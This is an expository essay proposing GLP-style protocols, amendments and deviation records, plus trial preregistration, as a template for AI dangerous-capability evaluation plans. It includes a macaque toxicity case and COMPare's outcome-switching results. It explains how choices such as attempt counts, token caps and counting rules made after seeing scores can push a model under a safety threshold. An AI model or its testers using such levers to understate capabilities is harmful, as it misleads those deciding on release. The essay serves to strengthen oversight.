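# Pre-specified protocols, amendments and deviation records as a template for AI evaluation plans

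## What an evaluation plan fixes, and how later choices change the result

An evaluation plan states, before testing begins, which tests the testers will run on an AI system, how they will score them and what they will conclude from each possible result. AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities and use the scores to decide whether and how to release them. Without a dated plan, readers of the final report cannot tell whether the testers chose their method before or after seeing the scores.

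Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) governs safety studies on drugs, pesticides and other chemicals. Each study follows a written, approved protocol. Staff record an intended change to the protocol as an amendment, with a reason, signature and date, and an unintended departure from it as a deviation. Preregistration serves a similar purpose in research. Scientists deposit a time-stamped plan before the data exist, so anyone can later compare the published paper with it. Clinical trials adopted preregistration first, and psychology followed. Similar practices at AI developers might expose changes that someone made to a test after seeing the results, depending on what the test consists of and which parts of it can change.

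### What a dangerous-capability evaluation decides

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it on its own. These evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of several large AI developers.

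Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, break the procedure into four steps. The testers work out how the model could cause harm. They design proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the harmful activity, such as troubleshooting questions in virology or a break-in on a practice network. They then try to get the model to do these tasks. If it can, the developer has to act, for instance by holding back the release or pausing training until it has dealt with the risk. If it can't, the developer concludes that the model probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this last inference usually goes unstated, and that it fails whenever the testers did not bring out the model's full ability.

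Several developers have published safety frameworks that name capability thresholds, such as the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making a biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold needs extra safeguards or, in some frameworks, a further risk assessment before release, so a low score saves the developer money and time.

The score also depends on the prompt, the scaffold and the elicitation effort. The prompt is the text that the model receives, including the task, the instructions and sometimes worked examples. The scaffold is the software around the model, which splits a task into steps, calls tools such as a command line, or combines several model calls. Elicitation is all the work that testers do to get the model's best performance, including prompts, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning (a short round of extra training). Elicitation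 effort is the amount of that work, which testers can count in attempts, staff hours or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the possible gain from elicitation to the gain from five to twenty times more training compute.

Last, the plan fixes the pass criterion, the rule that turns a score into a conclusion. A model passes a test for dangerous abilities by scoring low. There is no agreed way to set the threshold; the Frontier Model Forum mentions the performance of human experts, data from realistic simulations, and expert judgment with a safety margin. Some developers have published scores with no threshold. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a review of reports from the time of Anthropic's Claude Opus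 4, found that Google DeepMind had declared its models free of dangerous cyber abilities without naming its thresholds or saying what would change its mind. The scores were low enough to make the claim plausible, but there was no stated threshold for judging a higher score on the next model.

### One model, several scores

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each task in a test per attempt, and the developer will add safeguards if the model scores 20% or more. With one attempt per task, the expected score is 5%, well below the 20% threshold.

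Now allow ten attempts, and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.95^10, about 0.60, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

The expected score is now 40%, twice the 20% threshold, although the model, tasks and pass criterion are unchanged. The expected score passes the threshold when the number of attempts rises from four (18.5%) to five (22.6%), a difference that a reader would hardly notice in a methods appendix. Even a far weaker model, with a 1% success rate per attempt, passes it with 23 attempts. A 20% threshold is therefore ambiguous unless the number of attempts is specified.

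The plan also needs a rule for counting successes. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, distinguishes two that are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the share of tasks with at least one success in k attempts, while a stricter statistic requires all k attempts to succeed. Under the strict rule, the model above scores 0.05^10, which is effectively zero. Either rule can be appropriate, since an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success, while a bank that wants an automated clerk needs it to work every time. The choice becomes a problem when testers make it after seeing the scores.

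The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent and that every task is equally hard for the model. At the opposite extreme, a model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others scores 5% whether it gets one attempt or ten. Real models fall somewhere between. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the 79 tasks (57%) of the Intercode benchmark, and a second model did so in 39 (49%). The two counting rules disagree on exactly these tasks, so the choice of rule alone would move the first model's score by 57 percentage points. For tests in which people try to break through a model's safety guardrails, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers choose the attempt budget in advance and report the whole sequence of results, because otherwise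 they can pick the number of attempts that gives a favourable result.

Testers can also vary how long each attempt may run. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular gave models far larger token budgets than evaluators typically allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also describes a hypothetical model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which would put it over the threshold in the example above. An average run at the higher cap cost only about $10. In another experiment, on simulated company and factory networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator. This makes it hard to argue that a low cap reflects what real attackers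 could manage.

A larger study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect in time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models on AISI's cyber tasks, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

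Evaluators can have an honest reason for setting a low token cap. To track progress over time, AISI has kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, and it acknowledges that both choices artificially lower success rates. Without the cap, the models solve so many of the tasks that nobody can calculate a time horizon. The low cap is sensible for comparing this year's models with last year's but poor for ruling out danger. If evaluators wrote a plan beforehand, readers would know which of these purposes the result was meant to serve.

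Choices like these combine into many possible versions of an experiment. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The versions differed in model family, system prompt, question content, the treatment of outliers and a few other settings. Some showed strong, human-like anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher who chose a version after seeing the results could have published any of these findings.

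### Confirmatory and exploratory analysis

The 40% figure also applies to significance testing. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. In ten independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is again 1 − 0.95^10. A psychologist who measures ten outcomes and writes the paper about a significant one is reporting a result that chance alone would produce about two times in five.

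This is why statisticians separate confirmatory from exploratory analysis. Confirmatory analysis tests what the plan named in advance, ideally a single primary outcome, while exploratory analysis looks for patterns the plan did not name. Exploration is legitimate, but a pattern found this way needs a fresh test before anyone relies on it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) used both kinds of analysis. The study first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, it registered the finished protocol, together with a rule for which future models would count. The confirmatory test used the first eligible model released afterwards, xAI's Grok 4.20, so nobody could have tuned the protocol to its answers. Five later models served as exploratory follow-ups.

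Vaccaro also recommends that researchers disclose the trials they ran before the plan. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one is not necessarily wrong, but the researcher may have kept that prompt because it gave the expected answer.

The two readings of the formula lead to different conclusions in tests for dangerous capabilities. If one of ten tests of a non-existent effect comes out positive, the finding is false. But if a model succeeds at a hacking task once in ten attempts, it has the ability, barring a lucky guess or a memorised solution. A dangerous capability is therefore a real finding even if the search that revealed it was unplanned. Low scores are the ones to distrust in these tests, especially if they fell after somebody changed the method.

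### Who wants which score

Scientists usually want to find an effect, because journals and careers reward novelty, and preregistration developed as a defence against searching until one appears. A developer testing for danger may prefer to find nothing. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes the risk that companies design safety evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Evaluations can also understate risk without bad intent, since a hurried test can give the same low score as a rigged one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate the risk.

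Developers sometimes advertise a model's ability with a benchmark that is also used to test for risks, and they want a high score when advertising. For example, the Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair problems, among the common tests for risky autonomous abilities, and developers have also used it to advertise how well their models write code. A company therefore has a reason to put more effort into running the benchmark for its launch announcement than for its safety report. Comparing the evaluation plans for the two runs would show the difference in attempts, scaffold and budget.

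Because testers are tempted to push a result in one direction, a rule about changes can be stricter in that direction. The elicitation guidelines from METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomy, let testers correct for spurious failures after seeing them, such as when a bug cut off the instructions or the model refused on ethical grounds. Testers may fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They should not use their discretion over excluded and repeated runs to lower the total, and METR treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation by them. The asymmetry is still sound for a danger test, but a rule for an advertised score would have to restrict changes that raise the score.

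The Frontier Model Forum sees a case for preregistration, as a guard against fishing for results and changing the criteria afterwards. It adds that preregistration may sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover an experiment's flaws only while running it. That is a good argument against a plan that cannot be changed, but a much weaker one against a GLP-style plan, which staff may amend as long as they keep the old version, the new version and the reason on file.

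### Four questions for any evaluation

1. What did the testers fix beforehand? The list should run from the exact model version, prompts and scaffold to the number of attempts, the token budget, the grounds for excluding a run and the pass criterion. A plan that names the tasks and forgets the attempts leaves both 5% and 40% open.

2. Who held the plan? The researchers behind *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) worried that a criterion in ordinary language is easy to reword after an inconvenient result. They locked their prompts, criteria and judging scripts in a version-control system before collecting data, so that any tampering would show in the file's history. This is a real safeguard if someone else has a copy. Whoever controls the only copy of such a history can rewrite it.

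3. What changed? Here the order of events matters (before the results, or post hoc, after the testers had seen at least some of them), and so does the direction in which the change moved the score.

4. Could an outsider see the change? *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting on AI evaluations, includes the question of whether a publicly verifiable plan existed before the developers of an evaluation built it. A company can keep a flawless internal log of every amendment and still publish only the final score, in which case the log protects the company's own managers from error and gives everyone else nothing to check.

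## Good Laboratory Practice: protocol, amendment and deviation in a toxicology study

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may test a new drug in people, and it relies on animal studies that the manufacturer runs or pays a laboratory to run. FDA proposed rules for these studies in November 1976 and published the final version in December 1978, according to an FDA webinar (2017). FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978) states that the rules aim to assure the quality and integrity of the safety data that companies file. FDA can inspect only so many laboratories. Its *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016), a proposal to revise the rules, explains that the agency looks to laboratory managers and sponsors (those who commission or submit a study) to keep the data reliable.

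The American rules are Part 58 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the section on protocols is 21 CFR 58.120. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its own Principles of GLP in 1981 and revised them in 1997. The revised text, in OECD's *Council Decision Amending Annex II to the Council Decision* (1998), is meant to let countries accept each other's test data, so that nobody has to repeat a study for every market. The OECD calls the protocol a "study plan".

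### What the protocol fixes

Under section 58.120, which FDA's *Protocol and Conduct* presents alongside the OECD text, every study needs an approved written protocol that states the study's objectives and all its methods. The protocol names the test substance and describes the animals by species, sex, number, age and weight range. It gives each dose, usually in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and how and how often the animals will receive it. It also lists the type and frequency of every measurement, the records staff will keep and the proposed statistical methods.

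The experimental design must include methods for the control of bias. Scientists may choose the methods, and a common one is assigning animals to dose groups at random. Blinding is another, but section 58.130, on the conduct of the study, limits it for one important measurement, the examination of tissue under the microscope. The pathologist should have access to colleagues' notes on what they saw when they opened the body, evidently because FDA valued an informed reading more than a blind one.

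The requirement to include "all methods" is also less strict than it sounds. FDA's *1981 Questions & Answers* (1981), a digest of the agency's replies to laboratories, let a protocol refer to published literature or a standard operating procedure instead of describing an analytical method in full. Standard operating procedures are the laboratory's written instructions for routine work, such as calibrating a balance. Laboratory management approves changes to them, and the person in charge of a study cannot. Much of a study's method is therefore in documents outside the protocol, which have their own approvals and version histories.

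The OECD list includes more justifications than FDA's. The plan should justify the choice of animal and the route by which the substance enters the body, and it should give proposed start and end dates for the experiment. FDA's list included these dates in 1981, when the agency was still explaining to laboratories how to choose them, but no longer does. FDA probably dropped them in the 1987 revision, which changed the provisions on protocols and grew out of the agency's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984), a proposal to lighten the burden on laboratories.

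Neither list includes a pass criterion. Toxicologists often summarise a study by the highest dose at which they saw no harm, but they derive that figure from the results. The omission does limited damage because FDA's reviewers, not the people who ran the study, make the scientific judgment about the product. An AI developer that tests its own model and then decides whether to release it would need the criterion in the plan.

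The protocol carries the dated signature of the study director, the one scientist responsible for the whole study, and the date the sponsor approved it. Under the OECD Principles, quality assurance staff also verify that the plan is complete, and management and the sponsor approve it where national law requires. Both rule sets define the study initiation date as the day the study director signs. The OECD also defines an experimental starting date, the day staff collect the first data. An inspector can compare the two dates to see whether the study director signed the plan before data collection began.

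The rules on changes apply only once the protocol is signed, so scientists can rewrite a draft protocol as often as they like without recording the changes in the study file.

The protocol also leaves room for exploratory research. Pathologists at one firm asked FDA whether they could take tissue from the animals in a regulated study for their own research. FDA replied that the protocol should mention the tissue and its exploratory purpose, and that the final report must include any effect that would influence the interpretation of the main study.

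### Amendments and deviations

The OECD defines an amendment as "an intended change to the study plan after the study initiation date", and a deviation as "an unintended departure from the study plan after the study initiation date". Weighing the animals on Tuesday instead of Monday because a balance broke is a deviation, while the study director's decision to have them weighed twice a week from then on is an amendment.

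Amendments and deviations also require different paperwork. The study director justifies an amendment, approves it by dated signature and files it with the plan. For a deviation, the director writes a dated note that describes, explains and acknowledges what happened. The note is kept with the raw data, beside the measurements the deviation may have affected. Staff who notice a deviation must document it and tell the director, who assesses its effect on the study and corrects what can still be corrected.

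The American text is less tidy. Section 58.120 requires every change to an approved protocol, and the reason for it, to be documented, signed and dated by the study director, and kept with the protocol. The section doesn't define a deviation, and the American cell is blank in the deviations row of FDA's own comparison with the OECD rules. The word appears in section 58.35(b)(5), which requires the quality assurance unit to determine that nobody deviated from a protocol or standard operating procedure "without proper authorization and documentation". This fits poorly with the OECD definition, since nobody can authorise an accident in advance. In the American sense, it seems, a deviation can be deliberate. In its comments on the 2016 proposal, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade association, found FDA's meaning unclear and asked for a definition (BIO, 2017).

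In 1981, FDA distinguished one-off changes from lasting ones. If unforeseen circumstances shift a single weighing or sample collection, staff need to report it only in the raw data and the final report. If they lead to a systematic change, the protocol needs an amendment, which "need not be made in advance" but should follow as quickly as possible.

Changes to laboratory records, like changes to protocols, must be documented. Under section 58.130, a person who corrects an entry must leave the original legible, give the reason, and sign and date the correction. For computer systems, the OECD asks for a full audit trail that links each change to the person who made it.

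The dates on the data matter as much as the dates on the amendments. If an amendment dated day 20 drops a blood test from the remaining schedule, the entries for days 1 to 19 show what the test had found by then, so an inspector can see whether the study director might have had a motive for dropping it. Neither rule set forbids a change after staff have seen results or requires the director to declare what he or she had seen. A ban on such changes would be unworkable in toxicology, because staff look at the animals every day and sometimes have to act on what they see.

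### The macaques on day 3

Lanning and Chen (2022) presented a case of this kind in *Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Case Studies*, at an FDA event on inspections on July 20, 2022. Both worked on the agency's GLP inspections. The study had 36 cynomolgus macaques, half male and half female, with six untreated controls and ten animals at each of three doses. The protocol prescribed slow intravenous injections twice a day for four days and once a week after that. The study was to last 28 days, followed by 14 days without treatment to see whether the animals recovered.

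On day 2, the high-dose females showed signs of toxicity after the morning injection, and three of the five got worse after the afternoon one. The males and the females on lower doses looked normal.

On the morning of day 3, the high-dose females were even sicker after their injection. High-dose males now had mild signs of illness, and laboratory tests on the affected animals suggested dehydration and failing kidneys.

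At noon, the study director and the clinical veterinarian decided to stop dosing all high-dose females. The director drafted an amendment and sent it to the sponsor for signature, as the laboratory's own procedure required. The director also emailed the technical staff to stop the injections.

At 4 p.m., the staff dosed every animal except the high-dose females. Three of those females continued to deteriorate, and staff euthanised them.

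On day 4, the staff dosed all the other animals again. The sponsor signed and returned the amendment, the study director signed it, and the study staff received copies. The remaining animals survived to the end of the study, and their tissue showed dose-dependent kidney damage.

Lanning and Chen then asked the audience whether a protocol deviation had occurred. Three of the four possible answers were no, either because the amendment covered the change, because the email covered it, or because the reason was animal welfare. The fourth was yes, because the amendment did not cover the change. The slides leave the answer to the discussion, but there is little doubt that it is yes. The next slide cites the quality assurance unit under section 58.35(b)(5), and the closing summary describes the case as a failure to identify and issue deviations when required.

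The decision to stop was plainly right, but at 4 p.m. on day 3 the approved protocol still required a second injection. The amendment was an unsigned draft, and an email to technicians is not a signed revision on file with the protocol. The staff therefore deviated from the approved protocol that afternoon, and perhaps again on the morning of day 4, since the slides do not give the time of the signatures. The animal welfare reason for this belonged in a deviation record. Three lines would have been enough to state that the director and the veterinarian stopped the injections at noon on day 3 because of severe toxicity, and that an amendment was on its way to the sponsor.

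Without those lines, the file would contain only a record of missed injections, a protocol that required them and an amendment with a later date. A reader could suspect that a technician forgot the dose and that the director covered for it the next day. Anyone comparing the kidneys of the two sexes also needs to know that, if the injections began on day 1, the high-dose females received five of the eight injections that the protocol prescribed for the first four days, while the high-dose males received all eight.

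The case fits neither the OECD definition of an amendment nor that of a deviation, because the stop was intended but took effect before anyone had approved it. It is also hard to reconcile with FDA's 1981 advice, which allowed an amendment to follow the change as long as it followed quickly. One way to reconcile them is to say that a late amendment covers the days after the signature and that the hours before it need a separate record. That reading is sensible, but FDA did not state it explicitly in 1981, and Lanning and Chen presented their opinions as their own rather than the agency's.

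The study director could have closed the gap sooner by signing the amendment without waiting for the sponsor. Section 58.120 requires only the director's signature on a change; the sponsor's was required by the laboratory's own procedure. If the director had signed at noon, the amendment would have been in force under federal rules four hours before the afternoon dosing. The director would also have had to document the departure from the laboratory's procedure, but the animals' treatment would have matched the protocol.

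Lanning and Chen list the six most common findings from GLP inspections, and the first is the quality assurance unit's failure to catch such deviations. They gave no counts, so the list does not show how many laboratories had this problem or how often the missing record hid a change that mattered. It suggests that after more than forty years of these rules, laboratories with full-time staff assigned to catch departures from their own protocols still miss some.

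### The people who look for departures

The citation in the macaque case went to the quality assurance unit. This unit must be separate from the people who direct and conduct the study it monitors. Its staff keep a copy of every protocol, inspect the study at intervals, and report problems to management and the study director. At the end they check that the final report describes the methods accurately and matches the raw data, and they sign a statement listing the dates of their inspections.

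The quality assurance unit can be a single person, as FDA confirmed in 1981, if that person has enough time for the work. Someone who works on one part of a study may not do quality assurance for its other parts, but may do it for a different study. The laboratory's chief executive may not serve as study director, because the head of quality assurance would then be checking a study run by the person they report to. These rules separate the checkers from the study, but the checkers are still employees of the laboratory or contractors it chose, and the laboratory has an interest in keeping its customers.

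FDA inspectors provide an outside check. In 1981, they aimed to visit each American laboratory every two years, and examined one study in progress and one finished study. They also audited submitted reports against their raw data and inspected laboratories in response to tips or suspicious figures. If they found serious departures from the rules, the agency sent the laboratory a letter, and the laboratory had ten days to reply. If a laboratory refuses inspection, FDA will not consider the study in support of an application. The applicant must still submit the results if another law requires them, so a company cannot avoid that duty by having the laboratory refuse inspection.

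Inspectors may read and copy the protocol, the amendments, the deviation records and the raw data. But section 58.15 exempts the quality assurance unit's records of the problems it found and the actions that followed. In 2017, BIO feared that FDA was about to end this exemption and argued that quality assurance staff would stop writing down their findings if inspectors could read them. The OECD accepts, in its answers to frequently asked questions, that national inspectors may sometimes need to see these reports to verify that quality assurance works, but says they should never use them as an easy way to find a laboratory's faults. The exemption is defensible because it keeps only the internal criticism private, and inspectors can still see what the plan was and what the staff did.

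The final report must describe all circumstances that may have affected the quality of the data, including any such deviations from the protocol. If staff discover a deviation after the study has ended, they add it to both the report and the study records. Once the study director has signed the report, staff correct it through further amendments, with reasons, signatures and dates. According to OECD guidance posted in August 2026, such an amendment should contain both the original passage and the changed one, so that readers can easily see the difference.

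The OECD applies a similar rule to disagreements between pathologists, whose reading of a tissue slide depends on judgment, and this rule is the closest GLP comes to a record of rescoring. When a second pathologist reviews the slides while the study is still open, the laboratory should keep all correspondence about differences that could affect the study's conclusions, including its conclusion about the highest dose that causes no harm. When the review comes afterwards and the findings differ significantly, the final report should explain how the pathologists resolved the differences and what changed in the original interpretation.

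Even when a laboratory records its corrections properly, the regulator may not see them. In their other case, Lanning and Chen described English translations of foreign study reports that omitted paragraphs or had the wrong tables. Some laboratories had not translated the amendments to the report at all, so FDA's reviewers had an English text without the corrections made in the original language.

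### How the master schedule exposes a missing study

Amendments and deviations record changes within a study, but they don't show whether a sponsor ran the study twice and submitted the better result. GLP addresses this with the master schedule, a list of all regulated studies at a laboratory. The American version is indexed by test substance and gives the type of test, the animals or cells, the starting date, the current status, the sponsor and the study director for each study.

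A study goes onto the schedule when management approves the protocol and stays there until the director submits a signed final report, as FDA explained in 1981. Suppose a sponsor pays a laboratory for two 28-day studies of the same compound. The first finds kidney damage and the second doesn't, and the application mentions only the second. An inspector who looks up the compound will find both entries and can ask for the missing report. The laboratory may replace the sponsor's name with a code, but must reveal the code to FDA on request.

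A study that is stopped early also keeps its entry in the schedule. The OECD guidance requires the laboratory to update the study's status there and to issue an amendment explaining why the study ended. Some national authorities also expect a summary of the key findings up to that point. If a sponsor abandons a study on day 10 because the animals are doing badly, there will therefore be a dated explanation on record.

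The OECD defines the master schedule as an aid for assessing workload and tracking studies. It also has value as evidence because each study is listed before anyone knows the result.

The schedule has gaps. Each laboratory keeps its own, so a sponsor who places two studies with two laboratories appears once on each, and an inspector at one of them sees nothing odd. The American schedule also covers only safety studies that a company intends to use to support an application. Part 58 excludes basic exploratory work to find out whether a substance has any use. BIO complained in its comments that the word "intended" leaves the boundary vague, and worried that FDA might apply the rules to too much early research. The vagueness could also let a company decide after a bad result that a study had only been exploratory. That would be hard for a study with a signed GLP protocol, because the study is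 already on the schedule.

### General plans for routine studies

The OECD allows a laboratory to write one general study plan for its short-term studies, which it defines as brief studies with widely used, routine techniques, and add a supplement for each study instead of writing a full protocol every time. A laboratory that runs the same bacterial test for genetic damage on a hundred chemicals could describe the bacteria, the procedure and the statistics in the general plan. Each supplement would then need little more than the chemical's name and batch, the concentrations and the dates. The final report can likewise be a standard text with an extension for each study.

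The arrangement saves time and makes unusual choices easier to spot. A different concentration range for chemical 63 might go unnoticed among a hundred complete protocols, but it is easier to see in a one-page supplement that contains little else. The laboratory must keep track of which version of the general plan applied to each study, because a revision affects every later test.

The American rules have no equivalent. When a laboratory asked whether each study needed its own sponsor-approved protocol, FDA said yes. The 2016 proposal did define short-term studies, but BIO wanted the definition reworded because it seemed to exclude in vitro studies.

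### The revision that FDA proposed in 2016

FDA published the proposal on August 24, 2016. It would have required each laboratory to run a complete quality system, with more duties for management and more written procedures, and it would have updated the rules for studies conducted at multiple sites. The agency estimated the cost at about $52 million a year and said it lacked the information to quantify the benefits.

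Two of the proposed changes would have affected the procedures described here. First, FDA agreed with companies that the quality assurance unit should no longer have to maintain the master schedule and copies of the protocols. Critics considered this duty outdated because laboratories now keep such records on computers. Second, the sponsor would have had to review, approve, sign and date every amendment before the laboratory carried it out. BIO called this impractical and warned that it could delay necessary changes and harm animals. The macaque case supports this objection. The proposed wording would have made the laboratory's self-imposed delay a federal requirement, and a study director whose animals were dying would have had to either wait for the sponsor or break the rule.

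FDA does not appear to have finalised the proposal, though the evidence is indirect. Section 58.35, as published on the legal reference site FindLaw, still requires the quality assurance unit to keep the master schedule. In November 2023, FDA sought to extend its existing approval to collect records under Part 58 (*Good Laboratory Practice Requirements for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies*, 2023). It was again asking for comments on those record-keeping requirements in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Requests Comments on Lab Study Info Collection Process* (2026). American laboratories thus still seem to work under the 1978 rules, which FDA revised in 1987 and in smaller ways since.

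### A perfect record of a poor test

A laboratory can follow its protocol exactly and still learn nothing useful. In 1981, FDA was asked whether GLP inspectors should comment on the scientific merits of a protocol. It answered that they should not, because inspectors observe and verify, while the agency's reviewers judge the science. When a quality assurance officer without training in pathology asked how to audit a pathologist's findings, the answer was that the quality assurance unit checks that people followed the protocol and that the report reflects the data, and does not second-guess scientific procedures. The scientists who design the study judge whether it has enough animals and suitable doses, with the help of published guidelines and advice from regulators.

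The macaque study shows how much can depend on that design. Blood tests found signs of kidney impairment at the middle and high doses. If the sponsor had chosen the study's low dose as its highest, those tests would probably have found none. With no sick females on day 2 and no emergency at noon on day 3, the staff would have had nothing to amend, and the quality assurance unit would have signed its statement. The substance would have looked safer than it was, much as a model can look safer under a low token cap. FDA's reviewers might have noticed that the doses were too low, but only by reading the protocol as toxicologists, because the amendment file would not have shown the problem.

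The record does give those reviewers an honest account of the test. They can see the doses in the signed protocol, ask why nobody went higher, and check whether and when the doses changed during the study. A reviewer with only the final report must trust that its methods section describes the original plan.

Very few people get that benefit, because neither rule set requires a laboratory to publish its protocol, amendments or deviation records. The laboratory keeps them in an archive that only authorised staff may enter, and inspectors can ask to see them. FDA keeps its inspection reports internal until it has finished acting on them. Outsiders who then request one under the Freedom of Information Act receive a copy with the trade secrets removed. A doctor or rival toxicologist who doubts a published safety study therefore has no plan to compare it with, unlike someone reading about a clinical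 trial listed in a public registry.

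## Clinical trials and psychology: registered plans compared with published results

Investigators enter a clinical trial's design in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, ideally before they enrol the first patient. The entry names the secondary outcomes and the primary outcome, which is the one measurement that will answer the main question. The registry dates each version and keeps the old ones. American and European law requires registration for many trials, and in 2005 the editors of leading medical journals began requiring it before they would consider a trial for publication.

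Psychologists and other social scientists followed about a decade later. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, count 38 preregistrations in 2012 and 36,675 by the end of 2019 on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a website where researchers deposit plans and data.

A public plan can deter researchers from making post hoc changes, because they know that others may notice. It also makes changes detectable to anyone who compares the plan with the paper, but they are detected only if someone makes that comparison. In medicine and psychology, there is strong evidence that public plans make changes detectable and suggestive evidence that they prevent some. The evidence also suggests that the other changes often go unnoticed.

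### Outcome switching in five medical journals

Outcome switching means that a paper's outcomes differ from those the investigators named in advance. According to the literature review *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, authors may drop a registered primary outcome, add a new one, swap a primary outcome with a secondary one, or change the time of measurement. Suppose an antidepressant trial registers mood at 12 weeks as its primary outcome, and the drug group is ahead at week 6 but no longer at week 12. If the paper presents the week 6 result as the main finding, someone who reads only the paper will think the trial succeeded.

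The best-known attempt to catch such switches as they happened is the COMPare project at the University of Oxford. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. The journals were the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard under which authors should report every pre-specified outcome and declare and explain any change.

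For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial began and, if there was none, used the last registry entry from before the start. A second researcher checked the comparison, and a senior academic repeated it. If authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported, so the project measured only undeclared changes.

The investigators had named 97 primary outcomes in advance, and the papers reported 76% of them correctly. Thirteen of the 67 trials had at least one primary outcome that the paper left out or reported only as another type of outcome. The papers reported 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. The authors also added new outcomes but declared only about 14% of them as new, leaving 365 undeclared, more than five per trial. Fifty-eight trials (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy.

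The 87% figure counts trials with reporting discrepancies, which did not necessarily make their results misleading. NEJM papers reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes correctly, yet 20 of the journal's 22 trials had a discrepancy somewhere, often in a long list of secondary outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues chose not to judge whether a switch made the treatment look better.

*Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a systematic review from 2015, collected 27 earlier studies that made this comparison. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues note that eight of the studies also examined the direction of the switches and found that switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials. The reviewers often could not tell whether a switch favoured significant results, because they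 had no access to outcomes that the trial authors had measured but left out.

Recent studies still find many discrepancies between registered plans and published results. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* found a different primary outcome in 8 of 45 trials (18%), different secondary outcomes in 30, and different key exclusion criteria in 35. These figures probably understate the changes made during the trials, because the study compared each paper with the final version of its registry entry and would miss an outcome that an investigator had edited to match the paper shortly before publication. To catch such edits, Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, used the version history on ClinicalTrials.gov to compare the earliest and latest entries for 54 trials,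 then checked whether the papers disclosed any changes.

Authors rarely explain such changes. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* examined studies that track a health measure before and after a new policy or programme. Of 202 outcomes that differed between protocol and report, the authors justified 56 (28%). They never justified moving an outcome from primary to secondary or the reverse.

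### How the journals replied

COMPare wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, within the journals' deadlines for letters. The letters listed which outcomes were missing or new, without commenting on motives. The journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials checked | Trials with undeclared discrepancies | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
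| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *NEJM* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

The *BMJ* and *Annals* put the letters online at once, while *The Lancet* took 150 days on average. Only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction of its outcomes, which was 149 words long and appeared in the *BMJ*.

The editors' replies show why. *NEJM* wrote that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. Both *NEJM* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every pre-specified outcome, although the papers they published included outcomes that had not been pre-specified. *Annals* editors called pre-specification "not an altar at which to worship" and objected that nobody can design a perfect trial in advance. That is true, but COMPare had accepted every change that the authors declared.

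*Annals* also argued that protocols were a better guide than registries, which it considered vague and often outdated. None of its five trials had a publicly available pre-trial protocol. One paper listed its protocol as available on request, but when COMPare asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* then corrected that statement in the paper. In April 2016, the journal began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had planned before COMPare complained.

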